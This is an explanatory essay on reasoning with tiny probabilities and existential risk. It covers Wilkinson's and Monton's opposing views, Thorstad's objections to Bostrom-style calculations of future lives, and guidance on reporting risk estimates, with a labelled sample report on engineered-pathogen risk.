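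The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that we should prefer a tiny chance of a vast benefit to a certain but modest one, and that the alternatives are worse. If you could save some lives for certain, you would presumably swap this for a 99.9% chance of saving vastly more. You would presumably then accept another swap that again reduced the chance by a thousandth of its value and greatly increased the number of lives. After 10,000 such swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000, and further swaps can make it as small as you like. If every swap was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the certainty you began with. Anyone who rejects this has to name a swap that was a mistake, although it looked just like the others, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Wilkinson also argues that people who refuse such gambles can end up basing their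 choices on things they can't affect, such as how well life went in an ancient civilisation.

Bradley Monton argues, by contrast, that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The usual reason for following expected value is that it works well over many similar choices. But Monton points out that each person lives only once, and nobody makes enough choices of this kind for a one-in-a-trillion chance to average out.

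It is hard to decide where to put the cut-off and what to apply it to. Suppose a factory's managers ignore any fault with a probability below 1 in a million. If there are 10,000 possible faults, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, they ignore all of them, although the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.5%. Applying the cut-off to the total probability of an accident solves this case, but then somebody has to decide which accidents to group together.

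Most serious work on existential risk differs from Pascal's mugging because the risks it addresses are not tiny. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, is 5%. The chance that one donation or one career makes the difference can be tiny, but the same is true of casting a vote or wearing a seat belt on a single journey. The case for a project most resembles the mugging when it depends on multiplying a tiny change in risk by an enormous number of future people.

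### Thorstad's objections

Mogensen cites a calculation of this kind by Bostrom, in which reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The calculation multiplies 10^16 possible future lives by a reduction of 10^−8. There would be 10^16 future lives if about a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or ten million centuries.

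Thorstad objects that such calculations overlook the risks in later centuries. Preventing extinction now doesn't save the whole of that future if something else is likely to cause extinction later. Suppose the risk after this century is 1 in 1,000 per century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last about 1,000 more, which would contain about 10^12 lives. The same reduction in this century's risk is then worth 10,000 lives rather than a hundred million.

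He also shows that a high level of risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and every century that humanity survives is worth the same. If the risk per century is r, people who survive this century can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one. Cutting only this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

(f × r) × (1 ÷ r) = f centuries

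If the risk is 20% per century, the expected future is five centuries, and halving this century's risk gains 10% of that, or half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it for this century gains 1% of fifty centuries, which is the same amount. The gain doesn't change because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future we can expect to protect. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century in either case.

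The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 1 in 10,000 in each later one. Halving this century's risk then adds 10% of an expected 10,000 centuries, or 1,000 centuries. Many people who work on existential risk believe something like this, for example because space settlements or safe advanced AI could protect humanity for a very long time. Thorstad thinks they need much stronger evidence that the risk will fall so far and stay there. Surviving would also be more valuable if the population grows, because later centuries could then be worth more than this one. Thorstad replies that birth rates in many countries suggest the population will shrink, so nobody should assume that humanity will fill all the space available to it.

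These objections are persuasive reasons not to multiply by 10^16 or more as if that future were assured, but they don't imply that reducing the risk of extinction is a poor use of money. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, if extinction would otherwise happen within their lifetimes. If the programme cost £10 billion, that would be £125,000 per life, without counting anyone yet to be born. It is more useful to ask whether a programme could achieve that reduction than how many people might live in a billion years.

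### How to report an estimate

The people who use an estimate will differ from the person who made it in their values, in what they stand to lose, and in how probable an outcome must be before acting is worthwhile, so a bare "3%" may be enough for some readers but useless to others. A good report includes a range, an explanation of where it came from, and a description of what would change it.

A report that gives a range should say what the range means. "1% to 10%" could mean that one forecaster is 80% sure the right answer lies between those figures, that two groups of experts disagree, or that a model gave those results for different inputs. It could also mean that the evidence cannot justify any single number in the range. These meanings call for different decisions, and readers can't tell from the numbers alone which one is intended. If the report also gives a central figure, it should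 say whether this is a median, a mean or something else.

The sources matter because several figures may have a single origin. Ten articles that quote one survey count as one piece of evidence. The report should also separate recorded data, model results and opinion, so that readers who reject one can see what remains.

The easiest part to leave out is what would change the estimate. An estimator can list a few events that would raise or lower the figure, with the new figure for each, as participants in the follow-up to the XPT did. It also helps to say how far the estimate might move after another month's work. An estimate of 3% that would probably stay close to 3% deserves more weight than one that could easily become 0.5% or 10%.

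A short report might look like this. The XPT's medians are real, and the figures in the second paragraph are invented.

> The chance that engineered pathogens will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 is between 0.8% and 3%. These figures are the median estimates of superforecasters and specialists, respectively, in a 2022 tournament. Individual estimates varied more widely. Both figures are opinions, and no past event can confirm either. We would raise the range to between 2% and 6% if terrorists released an engineered virus that spread from person to person. We think there is a 5% chance of such a release by 2035. We would lower the current range by about a third if every major supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders for dangerous sequences. We expect that another month's work would change either end of the current range by a factor of two at most.

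A government that trusts this range can compare it with its break-even point. If a measure would remove the whole risk at a cost of 0.5% of the potential loss, it is worth buying whichever group is right. If it costs 2%, the choice depends on whether the government believes the superforecasters or the specialists, so it has to look into their disagreement.
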